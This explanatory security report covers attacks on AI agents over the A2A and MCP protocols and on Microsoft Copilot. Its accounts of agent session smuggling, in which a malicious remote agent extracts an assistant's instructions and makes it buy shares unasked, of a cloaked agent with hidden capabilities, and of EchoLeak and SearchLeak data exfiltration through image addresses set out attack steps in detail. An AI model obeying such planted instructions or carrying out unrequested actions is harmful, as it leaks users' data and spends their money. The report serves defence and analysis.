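In the spoofing test, the researchers gave a model eleven cards, one genuine and ten imitations with small changes, and asked it to identify the genuine one. They tried several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 4. In the cloaking test, they put one agent with hidden capabilities among honest agents, gave the system ordinary tasks and scored its performance from 0 to 1.

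| Setting | Failures to pick the genuine card | Performance with honest agents | Performance with one cloaked agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 82.0% | 0.853 | 0.682 |
| Healthcare | 81.6% | 0.872 | 0.595 |
| Finance | 82.8% | 0.962 | 0.749 |

A model that picked one of the eleven cards at random would fail about 91 percent of the time, so these models did only a little better than guessing. This decision should not be left to a model, because two cards that differ only in an address can be equally plausible. A newer model may notice more of the clumsy imitations, but it cannot identify the right address if nothing in the text distinguishes it. Ordinary code that checked each card's signature against a key it already held for the hotel would have rejected all ten imitations.

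The cloaked agent went unnoticed in every trial. Signatures wouldn't have helped, because its operator could have signed the card. The travel application could partly protect the user by checking with the hotel-search company that hold h-48213 had become a reservation before reporting it as one, and by sending the agent only the guest's name and the hold, which would leave less data to steal. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring agents for behaviour that doesn't match their cards, but a caller with access only to messages and results can't detect a hotel agent copying data on its own servers.

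The experiment used sample code from September 2025, before version 1.0. Sample code rarely includes the protections of a production system, so the figures show what happens when developers add none. They don't estimate how many real A2A services would fail.

### The research assistant that bought shares

In Li and colleagues' spoofing test, the agent could avoid harm by choosing the right partner. Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42 studied what happens after an agent has chosen a malicious partner. The researchers built a financial assistant that could read a user's portfolio and buy shares with its buy_stock tool. It got market news over A2A from a remote research assistant, which the researchers had made malicious.

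In their first demonstration, the user asked for the portfolio and then for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the second request to the research assistant, which asked a series of questions before answering. These looked like requests for clarification, but in its answers the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools, the input those tools expected and its earlier conversation with the user. Its log has 17 entries between the original request and the final response. The user then received the news summary with no sign of this exchange.

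In the second demonstration, the research assistant again did its assigned job, but it also sent additional "requirements" that led the financial assistant to call buy_stock and buy 10 shares the user had never asked for. For this attack, the research assistant needed to know about the buy_stock tool, which it could have learned about from public information or from the first attack.

Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling, because the remote agent slips its own exchanges into a conversation that the other agent started. A2A has to let the remote agent ask questions, since a booking agent can't book a flight without knowing where the user wants to go. Unlike a malicious document, a malicious agent can read each answer and adapt its next question. The researchers could follow the exchange because they used a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably show only the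 final answer, so the user is unlikely to notice.

The developer of the financial assistant, which received the smuggled messages, could have stopped the purchase with a rule outside the model. Unit 42 mainly recommends pausing before any sensitive action and asking the user to approve it through a part of the application that the model can't influence. A user who had just asked for news could judge a request to buy 10 shares more easily than the package installation in the Sentry case, but would still have to be paying attention. A stricter rule would remove buy_stock from the agent's tools while it handles a news request.

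An approval prompt for purchases wouldn't have stopped the first attack, in which the assistant only answered questions. The most reliable protection there would be to give the part of the program that talks to the research assistant only the news request, so that it has no portfolio data to reveal. Unit 42 suggests a different check, context grounding, in which the client stores the purpose of the original request and compares each later message with it. This should catch an order to buy shares during a news task. It might miss a question about the user's holdings, because a research assistant could plausibly need to know which companies to cover, and because the comparison itself can be wrong.

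Unit 42 also recommends signed cards but acknowledges that they don't prevent a trusted agent from turning against its callers. It reported two successful demonstrations of this attack but no success rate, and it had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. How often it would work against well-built assistants is therefore unknown.

### Authority along a chain

The hotel's agent may need help from a third party, such as a payment company's agent to charge the €290. Suppose the user has given the travel application a token that permits booking, changing and cancelling all of the user's trips and charging the user's card. If the application sends this token to the hotel's agent, and the hotel's agent forwards it, the payment agent can do all of those things too. Let R₀ be the rights that the user gave the travel application, R₁ the rights that reach the hotel's agent and R₂ those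 that reach the payment agent. Forwarding gives

R₀ = R₁ = R₂.

The user would want each set to be smaller than the one before, because each agent receives a smaller part of the job:

R₀ ⊃ R₁ ⊃ R₂.

If each service accepts only tokens issued for it, the payment agent has to reject the forwarded token. The hotel's agent can call with its own credential instead, but that credential belongs to a company that charges thousands of guests, so it probably permits a charge to any of them. The payment agent receives a valid request from the hotel and can't tell that this job covers only a single charge of €290. A broad token can't limit the last agent in a chain to a specific job, because it describes only what an account may do in general.

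The last agent may not know which person the work is for. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, built an assistant and moved three of its specialist agents into separate services behind A2A. They found that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking. A specialist that knows only which agent called it can't apply different rules to a manager and a trainee. The engineers would choose A2A again, so they evidently thought they could fill this gap.

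A2A lets an agent ask for authority it lacks. The payment agent can set its task to "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. The hotel's agent can then put its own task for the travel application in the same state, passing the request back until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification recommends that the resulting credential go directly to the agent that asked for it. If the credential went back through the chain, every agent along the way could read it.

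The pause doesn't determine what the user has approved. Under a working draft of the specification that AGNTCY quotes, the paused state authorises nothing by itself, and an approval obtained this way doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. The draft leaves the meaning of the approval to the agents, the credential issuer or an extension. Each agent writes its own explanation for the agent before it, so a misled agent in the middle could describe a large charge as a small one. The user's approval is safe only if the credential names the exact charge and the last receiver checks it.

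### Permission for one task

AGNTCY wants to attach authority to a task instead of an agent, and its identity service already does part of this. An administrator can write rules that allow an agent to call a tool, forbid it, or require a person's approval. The service checks the rules at each call, so a change takes effect at the next call, without waiting for an old token to expire. However, the same rules apply to every task the agent performs, so an agent that may issue refunds can do so even when its task is to answer a question about breakfast.

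Agents still need a credential for one task. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout has become slow and to fix it if that is safe. The agent gives the job to a specialist agent, which reads the logs and concludes it needs to restart a service called payments-api. The restart requires approval, so both tasks pause and the engineer sees a request for that one action. If the engineer agrees, the issuer creates a credential like this one.

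| Content of the credential | In the example | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person who approved | Alex, the engineer | Action on behalf of nobody in particular |
| The agents involved | The specialist, acting for the first agent | Use by an agent outside the chain |
| A fingerprint of a cryptographic key | The key of the agent that will use it | Use by a thief who has copied the credential but not the key |
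| The task's ID | The task that the engineer started | Use in another task |
| Action and target | Restart payments-api | Other actions, or a restart of another service |
| Expiry time | Shortly after approval | Use much later |

The tool server that performs the restart checks all of this and then applies its own rules, because Alex may have approved something Alex isn't allowed to do. In the hotel booking, the equivalent credential would name one charge for hold h-48213. It should also state the €290 maximum, since "charge" alone would let the agent choose the amount.

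A credential of this kind would have blocked the unwanted share purchase if the brokerage had required one for each trade, since a request for market news would never have produced one. It would not have prevented the financial assistant's disclosures, because answering a question required no credential. It also can't enforce the purpose of a task. AGNTCY accepts that a tool server can't check a prose instruction such as "fix it if that's safe", although a person can consider it when approving an action.

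AGNTCY doesn't issue these credentials yet. Developers still have to agree on the credentials' format, including whether one approval can cover a second restart, and they have to connect approval systems to A2A's paused state. They also need a standard way for a caller to name the operation it wants in an A2A message. Until then, the tool servers do all the enforcement in AGNTCY's example. That is sensible, since the restart happens there. But by the time a tool server blocks the restart, the specialist may have made several calls for a job it should have refused at the start.

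### Is prompt injection A2A's problem?

Li and colleagues argue that securing multi-agent systems is mainly a problem of what protocols define, and that A2A needs a secure version with verifiable cards and capabilities, much as HTTPS strengthened HTTP. Unit 42, by contrast, says its own attack reveals no vulnerability in A2A and would affect any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation. The A2A specification requires implementations to clean user-provided content "to prevent injection attacks", but this requirement appears in the registration of a data format and includes no method for doing so.

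The strongest reason for leaving the problem to implementations is that a protocol carries text without interpreting it. "Which companies does the user own?" may be a reasonable question from a research assistant or the first step of a theft, and no message format can distinguish the two. The agent that receives the question can judge it against what the user asked for and what its own tools can do. Li and colleagues' results give this view some support. They repeated all six of their attacks on another protocol, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and the false cards succeeded 98 percent of the time. ANP builds cryptographic identities into its lowest layer, as Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, but an agent that chooses its partners by their descriptions can evidently still choose the wrong one. Similarly, a fraudulent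 shop can have a valid HTTPS connection.

A filter that reads only the text of messages can miss attacks that depend on the protocol. In one of Li and colleagues' attacks, a caller opens many tasks that need more information and never supplies it, until the agent has no capacity left for other callers. Each message looks harmless on its own. The researchers placed NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter, in front of the system, and the attack still succeeded 85 to 91 percent of the time. Limiting each caller to 20 unanswered tasks would be a better defence, and ordinary code could do it. The specification recommends rate limits but doesn't mention this one.

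Li and colleagues also suggest putting stricter instructions in the host agent's system prompt, such as telling it to remove scripts from whatever a remote agent returns. They give no measurements of how well this works, and the Sentry attack succeeded even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Ordinary code is better suited to removing scripts because it doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

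A2A can't make these decisions, but it could do more to help the programs that do. Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-CaMeL worked because each request kept the instructions apart from the data that tools had returned. A2A messages can already hold text and structured data in separate parts, and they have a field for additional information. But the core protocol has no standard label that the travel application could use to mark a guest review as a stranger's words before passing it on. A dishonest caller could leave such a label off, so a receiver should use it only to reduce its trust in a text, never to increase it. The label would still let an honest caller that had read something malicious warn the next agent in a form that ordinary code could act on. Today the caller has to put that warning in prose, which the next model may not act on.

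## Tool servers that fetched any address an agent gave them

A tool server that fetches web addresses lets whoever supplies an address choose where the server sends its request. Many tools need to fetch addresses, for example to read documentation or convert an online PDF into plain text. If the server doesn't check where an address leads, it has a flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF), and an outsider can use it to contact machines they can't reach directly.

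Suppose the hotel-search company adds a tool called read_hotel_page so that the agent can look up a hotel's parking rules. One of the Lisbon reviews gives an address and suggests looking there for current prices. The agent passes the address to read_hotel_page. The server requests the page from its own machine and returns the response to the agent. If the address belongs to an internal page of the hotel-search company, the agent receives the contents of that page.

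The request can reach services that the reviewer can't, because the tool server is inside the company's firewall. Companies often let internal services accept requests from any machine inside the network without a login, since the firewall keeps everyone else out. Machines rented from a cloud provider can also get the credentials of the account they run under from a metadata service, at an address that works only from the machine itself. Security Horror's *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) describes how researchers gave that address to MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool server that converts files to text, and received Amazon cloud credentials. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud*, this works on machines that use the older version of Amazon's metadata service.

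The token checks that MCP requires don't prevent any of this, because the caller is allowed to use the tool and the argument has the right format. When OX Security reported in December 2025 that MarkItDown would also read local files, Microsoft replied that this was "working as designed", since the server has only the privileges of the user who starts it. That answer is fair when someone runs MarkItDown on a laptop and picks the addresses personally, but it fails when the server runs in a company's cloud and an agent picks addresses after reading strangers' text. A stranger who lacks the server's privileges can then effectively choose the address.

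### The five disclosures of 2026

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural and predicted that, if so, teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations have since fixed SSRF flaws Mohiuddin found in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

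The most detailed public record covers CVE-2026-14540, a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. In MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), Google explains that the toolbox cleaned the parameters callers supplied, but a caller could still send a path that made the destination website reply with a redirect, which tells a program to fetch a different address. The toolbox followed redirects without restriction and never checked the IP address it was about to contact. A check on the original address alone would have missed the attack. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding, a trick in which a name leads to a different machine after the check.

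Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, which counts as high. The US National Vulnerability Database later gave it 6.1, as exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) shows. The scores use different versions of the rating system and rest on different assumptions. Google assumed that an attack needs no action by a user, while the database's analysts assumed that it does, according to AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-14540 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026). Both assumptions can hold, because an attacker who can call the toolbox directly needs no help, while one who plants text has to wait until someone's agent reads it. The record listed no known exploitation when Google published it on 31 July.

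OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the same toolbox's tool for paging through health records. The tool took the address of the next page from the caller without checking it. The consequence was worse because this exposed the server's credential as well as its network position. Google rated the flaw 8.4.

JPMorgan's server searched documentation and had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address's domain against an allowlist, and the other fetched whatever URL the caller supplied. Any agent that could call both could use the unchecked one, so the allowlist protected nothing on the internal network. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched a caller's URL, which suggests that a new feature introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin rated it medium severity. JPMorgan could have avoided the inconsistency by putting the check in one function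 that both tools had to use.

Weaviate's fix limited the address settings of its Google module to Google's hosts. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, had fetched URLs that others supplied. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have unresolved findings.

These cases support his prediction that unrelated teams would make the same mistake. They are weak evidence of how often teams make it, because he chose which servers to examine, and five successes in ten attempts would suggest a much higher rate than five in a thousand. Except in Google's case, the details come mainly from his own account.

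### Grafana's two repairs

Companies use Grafana to monitor the health of their systems. Fogel (2026), in *Valid, But Never Issued*, points out that its dashboards and data sources can reveal a company's internal architecture and current incidents. Callers could use the X-Grafana-URL request header to specify which Grafana installation Grafana's MCP server should query, and the server then sent its requests there.

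Grafana Labs fixed its Grafana MCP server in two stages. Its *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026), published on 15 July, covers the first flaw, rated 8.6. An attacker without a login could put their own address in the X-Grafana-URL header, and the server would send its Grafana access token there. Version 0.17.1 stopped the token from going to unintended destinations. According to stack.watch's *SSR In Grafana mcp-grafana via X-Grafana-URL Header* (2026), it didn't restrict where the server could send requests.

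The second advisory, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026), followed on 11 August with a critical rating of 9.1. One tool let a caller choose the destination, method, path and body of a request and read the response. Even without a token, an attacker could use internal services that require no login. Version 1.1.0 fixed this.

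The rating was for an attacker who already had a basic account. SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers* describes how Pillar Security, which found the flaw, got around this requirement. The server checked only that a session ID had the right format, not that it had issued the ID, so an outsider could invent one and call tools with it. Together, the two weaknesses let an outsider reach internal addresses.

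### How common the flaw is

Published estimates of how many MCP servers will fetch any address an agent gives them range from about 1 percent to more than a third. The highest comes from BlueRock Security, which scanned over 7,000 public servers in early 2026 and counted those it classed as "potentially vulnerable".

The best available survey is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), which searched the source code of two thirds of the servers in the official MCP registry for fetches that lacked a check on the address. Kraishan inspected 42 of the matches by hand, found that 30 were real, and reduced the total in proportion. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) sent test requests to live servers on the internet. *ToFu* (2026) ran servers in a sandbox, fed their tools hostile inputs and recorded which destinations the servers contacted.

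| Source | Servers examined | Result for SSRF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlueRock, as reported by Security Horror | Over 7,000 | 36.7% potentially vulnerable |
| Padilla | 414 | 29 servers, or 7.0% |
| *ToFu* | 273 | 7 bugs, so at most 2.6% of servers |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | 191 servers, or 1.33%; 0.95% after correction |

BlueRock's figure is nearly forty times Kraishan's corrected one. Much of the gap probably comes from the word "potentially", because a tool can fetch any address without having an internal network to expose. Automated counts also tend to shrink on review. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a model flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities of all kinds in MCP servers. The researchers then had another model check a random 2,287 of the surviving reports, and it upheld only 438 before any human review.

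Padilla's count is less certain than one would expect from a live test, because one sign it used for SSRF was a delay of more than five seconds when a tool received an internal address. In the case Padilla describes most fully, the server took 11.9 seconds to respond to the metadata address and 0.3 seconds to respond to an unreachable one. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it doesn't show that credentials were available. A connection attempt that failed slowly would cause the same delay, and Padilla retrieved no content, for ethical reasons.

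Kraishan's 0.95 percent is best read as a minimum. The survey took at most 40 files from each project and covered only certain languages, so it would have missed Google's flaw, which is in a Go file. To check for missed flaws, Kraishan read 120 files that the scanner had cleared and found no unchecked fetches. But that result is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.5 percent of such files, so the scanner could have missed more flaws than it found. A few percent of servers seems a reasonable guess, with a higher share among those built to fetch things.

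### Protocol pivoting

In the examples so far, the attacker reaches one internal service through one tool server. Mohiuddin's larger concern is that a request could continue from there into another protocol. He named this protocol pivoting in a May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026). *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft he published the next month with his names in a different order, breaks it into four steps. Applied to the hotel booking, the steps might look like this.

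| Step | Whose identity the receiver sees | Check that would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The travel agent reads an instruction planted in a review | The hotel-search company's | The host keeps a stranger's text from choosing the next action |
| The agent calls an MCP tool, which contacts an internal service | The tool server's | The tool server checks the address, or the service requires a login |
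| The agent gives a task to the hotel's agent over A2A | The travel application's | The hotel's agent asks for authority that covers this task |
| The hotel's agent negotiates with an outside supplier | The travel application's | The supplier asks for proof that the user approved the deal |

The reviewer has no authority over any of these systems. But at each boundary, the receiver gets the identity of the program that passed the request on, not the reviewer's. The request gains authority because each receiver trusts the previous program without checking where the instruction came from.

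*Protocol Pivoting* calls this a new attack class, arguing that each protocol's designers assumed it would operate alone. But Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes SSRF and token passthrough as "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging", and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists SSRF under "Traditional Web Vulnerabilities". TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, the summary of a conference talk, takes a middle position, arguing that classic flaws do far more damage inside automation that agents control.

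The sceptics are right about SSRF, but Mohiuddin's claim of novelty is about the crossing between protocols. The best evidence for his view comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose agents passed a planted instruction from one to the next even though each had a working defence. A company could similarly test its MCP server and its A2A agent separately, find no fault in either and still be open to an attack that uses both.

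Pivoting is therefore a real problem that arises from combining protocols, but it isn't a new class of attack. The first step is prompt injection, and the later steps are confused deputy attacks, which Hardy described in 1988. If every receiver established whose authority a request relied on, an attacker could no longer gain authority by changing protocols. The attacker could still misuse the user's actual rights, but could do so within a single protocol.

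There is little evidence that anyone has carried out the full sequence. The five disclosures concern flaws in individual servers, and none shows a request crossing into A2A. Syed tested a scanner for the underlying flaws on purpose-built examples and left tests on production systems for later. The draft's claim that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements is overstated, because the audience check is compulsory. The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and expires on 3 December 2026.

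### Checking an address properly

The draft's advice on SSRF is sound. It requires tool servers to treat every argument as untrusted and to check the numerical address at the moment of connection. A web address usually contains a name, such as hotel.example, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into one or more numerical IP addresses. The timing of the check matters because whoever owns the name can change the translation at any time.

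A server that has to fetch public web pages could use this procedure:

```
repeat at most 4 times:
    refuse unless the URL uses HTTPS and a permitted port
    look up all IP addresses for the URL's host name
    refuse unless every one is in an allowed range
    connect to one of those addresses, without a new lookup
    if the response is not a redirect, return it
    otherwise, take the redirect's target as the new URL
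refuse
```

The limit of four allows the first request and three redirects. When the server connects to an IP address directly, it must still verify the website's certificate against the original hostname.

Suppose read_hotel_page receives an address at hotel.example. The server looks up the name and gets 203.0.113.20, which stands here for a public address, so it connects. The website replies with a redirect to rates.example. The server looks up that name, gets 10.0.0.5, and refuses to connect because addresses that begin with 10 belong to private networks. The agent receives an error instead of an internal page.

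Developers have left out each part of this procedure in real products. The search server mcp-searxng checked the host name against a list of forbidden names but never resolved it to an IP address, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026). Anyone who owned a domain could therefore get past the check by pointing a name that wasn't on the list at an internal machine.

Even after looking up the name, a server can fetch from an address it should block if its list of forbidden addresses has gaps. The same machine can be reachable through several notations, including IPv6 addresses that contain an IPv4 address. Vulners' *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) records that the official MCP Registry blocked private addresses but missed some of these forms. A list of permitted ranges is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the server then refuses any notation its developers forgot.

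A server pins an address by connecting to the one it has just checked, without looking up the name again. Without pinning, the server may look up the name a second time when it connects, and an attacker can change the answer between the two lookups. IBM disclosed a slow version of this flaw in its ContextForge gateway. A user with few privileges could register a tool at a harmless address and later change the name's DNS record. The gateway used the stored URL for every later call without repeating the check. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on the result of an earlier check in this way.

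Redirects caused the flaw in Google's toolbox and a similar one in PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents. According to a GCVE record, PraisonAI checked the first address and then let its web library follow redirects automatically. Some small projects have stronger protections. Glama's *Changelog* describes a server that looks up the name, checks the result and pins the connection, and Glama's *RELEASE NOTES v1.5.1* (2025) describes another that handles redirects itself and stops after three.

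Many tools don't need to fetch arbitrary pages. A documentation tool can accept a document's ID and build the address itself, and Grafana's server could have taken its destination only from an administrator's settings. If a tool has to reach one internal service, an exception should cover only that service. *Config v1.3.10* for LibreChat, an open-source chat application, now requires every exception to name a port, so that permission to use one program on a machine doesn't extend to the others. An exception that names a host still allows any private address the name resolves to, so the owner of the name has to be trustworthy.

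The host can't make these checks for the tool server, because the same name may resolve to different machines from the user's laptop and from inside the server's network, and only the server receives the redirects. The server's check can still contain a mistake, so Syed also recommends that the operating system or container restrict which addresses the server process may contact. If the hotel-search company had blocked read_hotel_page from the internal network this way, the missing address check would have exposed much less.

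Both protections control where a request goes but not what it carries. If planted text leads the agent to put a passport number in the address of a public website, the address passes every test above, and the website's owner can read the number in the server's log.

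## How displaying a Copilot answer could leak data

An agent can leak a passport number in a web address even if it has no tool for fetching pages, because the host, the program that displays its answer, may contact the address. Most models write their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. The host turns this text into something like a small web page. An ordinary chat answer is therefore an interface, like an A2UI form or an MCP Apps page.

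To show an image, a browser requests it from the address in the answer, and the request includes the full address. Suppose a review in the Lisbon search leads the model to end its answer with a picture from the reviewer's website and add the guest's passport number to the picture's address. The browser requests the picture as soon as the travel application displays the answer, and the reviewer finds the number in the website's log. The website can return a real photo of Lisbon, so the user may notice nothing. A link with the same address would leak the number only if the user clicked it.

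Researchers had already found the link version in several products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. A malicious email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide the results as invisible characters in a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its Amazon Q assistant by no longer turning text into links.

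### EchoLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Before the model writes an answer, software searches this material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract data from that context by sending an employee one email. The team called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

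*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the attack, which got past a different defence at almost every stage.

| Stage | Defence in place | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The email read like instructions to an employee and never mentioned AI |
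| Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files | Access checks on what the employee may read | The employee was allowed to read all of it |
| The model follows the email and puts private data in an address | Copilot's habit of naming its sources, which might have alerted the user | The email asked its recipient not to mention it |
| The answer contains the address | A filter that removes outside links and images | The filter missed a less common way of writing them |
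| The browser loads the image | A Content Security Policy (CSP) that lists permitted image sources | A permitted Microsoft service contacted the attacker's server itself |

Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by covering many common workplace topics in one long email.

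Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It used the employee's read access to internal files on behalf of a sender who had no such access.

The link filter failed because it read Markdown differently from the display program. Markdown lets a writer put a link's address on a separate line from the link's text. The filter didn't recognise this form, but the display program turned it into a working link or image. An MCP gateway has the same problem when it reads a request's header while the server acts on the body. The display program is a better place for the check because it has to work out the final address anyway to create a link.

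The CSP was a stronger defence and at first stopped the attack, but some of its nearly 30 entries permitted every server under a Microsoft domain. The researchers looked for a permitted server that would pass a request on. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but that route worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that fetched web content for anyone who gave it an address.

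The browser asked Teams for the image, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data. A CSP governs only the browser's requests, so it had no effect on the request from Microsoft's server. If Teams had replied with a redirect instead, the browser would have checked the new address against the policy and blocked it. The usual protections against SSRF wouldn't have helped either, because they block a server's requests to private addresses, and the attacker's server was on the public internet.

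### Severity, repair and exploitation

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, dates Microsoft's first repair work to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs announced the flaw. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high. The scoring details at GCVE (2025) show that both assumed an easy attack over the network, with no login and no action by the user. Microsoft also assumed that the harm would extend beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data, which made its score higher.

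There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against a real company. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists it as not exploited, and Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. This is fairly reassuring because Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service, so it could check its own records for suspicious requests. Victims would have had much less evidence, because a successful attack looked like a broken image.

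The discoverers give conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' question-and-answer page mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore outside emails. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added such options, which may explain the difference. This kind of setting would stop the attack before the display stage, but Copilot could no longer summarise a customer's emailed complaint or find a supplier's emailed invoice.

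### Rules for displaying a model's answer

A host that keeps using outside emails has to control what its display program contacts. Several rules can do this, alone or in combination.

| Rule | Cost | How data could still get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No images from outside addresses | Users lose photos and charts from the web | A link that the user clicks |
| A fixed list of permitted addresses | Other images don't appear, and someone has to maintain the list | A permitted service that forwards requests |
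| A proxy that fetches images for the browser | The host has to run the proxy and carry its traffic | The proxy passes on whatever the address contains |
| A click before loading | Interruptions, which users may learn to dismiss | A user who agrees without reading the address |
| Automatic loading only of addresses already public | The host needs an index of the web, and private pages cause warnings | The choice of address, which can carry a little data |

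Blocking outside images is the simplest rule, and most chat answers would lose little. But the rule has to cover every feature that can load an image. *Takedown* (2025) found a coding agent whose built-in diagram tool would load outside images without asking the user. A filter for ordinary Markdown images would have missed them.

Another program may also display the answer after the host does. People can talk to some agents through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack, which fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor points out that fetching the preview sends the same kind of request as a click, so a link can leak data as soon as the agent replies. The agent's developer can turn previews off where the app allows it, or remove unapproved addresses before sending the message.

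Checking answers for suspicious content is a poor substitute for controlling requests. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an assistant that automatically previewed web addresses and found that planted text could make it send data out with a probability of about 0.89. Checks on the assistant's written output missed 95 percent of the successful attacks because the answers looked harmless. The experiment ran entirely on a local test system, so the 0.89 figure is weak evidence about commercial products. The finding about output checks applies more widely, because a request made in the background needn't leave any trace in the answer.

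#### Fixed lists and proxies

Reddy and Gujral recommend limiting the fixed list to the application's own addresses and avoiding entries that cover a whole domain. Limiting the list to Microsoft's own addresses wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the Teams service belonged to Microsoft. Avoiding whole-domain entries would have stopped it, provided that Copilot didn't need that server for its own images. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their table of which defences would work is a prediction.

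A fixed list of allowed addresses is hard to keep safe because whoever adds an address has to know what every service there does with the requests it receives. A service that only stores pictures may be harmless today but leak data next year if another team adds a preview feature that fetches other addresses. The service's owner can reduce this risk by refusing to fetch addresses for callers who don't need it to.

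A proxy that fetches images for the browser hides the user's network address from the website. But if it fetches any address the model writes, it does exactly what the Teams service did. Reddy and Gujral propose a proxy that accepts only signed addresses, each with an expiry time. In the Lisbon booking, the travel application could sign the photo addresses when the search results arrive, before the model reads them. For a photo address a and an expiry time e, it would calculate

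t = HMAC(k, (a, e)),

where k is a key that the model never receives. If the model later adds a passport number to a, the tag no longer matches and the proxy refuses the request. This protection depends on when the application signs. If it signs whatever addresses appear in the finished answer, it approves the leak along with the photos. Signing early also means that the user won't see a picture that the model found somewhere else, unless another trusted part of the application signs that address too.

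#### Clicks and public addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a system that loads a link automatically only if a separate web crawler has already seen the exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If the crawler hasn't seen the address, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning that the link may share information from the conversation. OpenAI rejects a list of trusted sites as a complete solution because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would cause so many warnings that people would stop reading them.

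This rule would block the picture with the passport number, since no crawler could have seen that address before. It would also flag some harmless addresses, such as a booking confirmation page that the hotel created for one guest. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that OpenAI may show the user the information that would be sent. A user can judge "this will send your passport number to photos.example" much more easily than a long address. But the approval experiments showed that some people will approve the request anyway.

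An attacker can still leak a small amount of data without a warning by publishing many pages in advance and learning which ones the agent loads. A choice among N pages reveals at most log₂ N bits. With 1,000 pages that is about 10 bits, so two loads could reveal a six-digit security code, which has about 20 bits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to spell out longer secrets one character at a time. It also warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the safeguard and could build a feature without it.

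### SearchLeak and ReLeak

Copilot had a very similar flaw a year after EchoLeak. *SearchLeak* (2026), published by the security company Varonis on 15 June, describes how the company got private data out of Copilot's search page. The victim had to click one link, which led to Microsoft's real website and contained search text that Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found in an image address.

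Microsoft's output check turned any web page code in the answer into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image by the time the check ran. Varonis concludes that a host must clean the output as it displays it. The host can still show words as they arrive, as long as it waits to create an image until it has received and approved the complete address.

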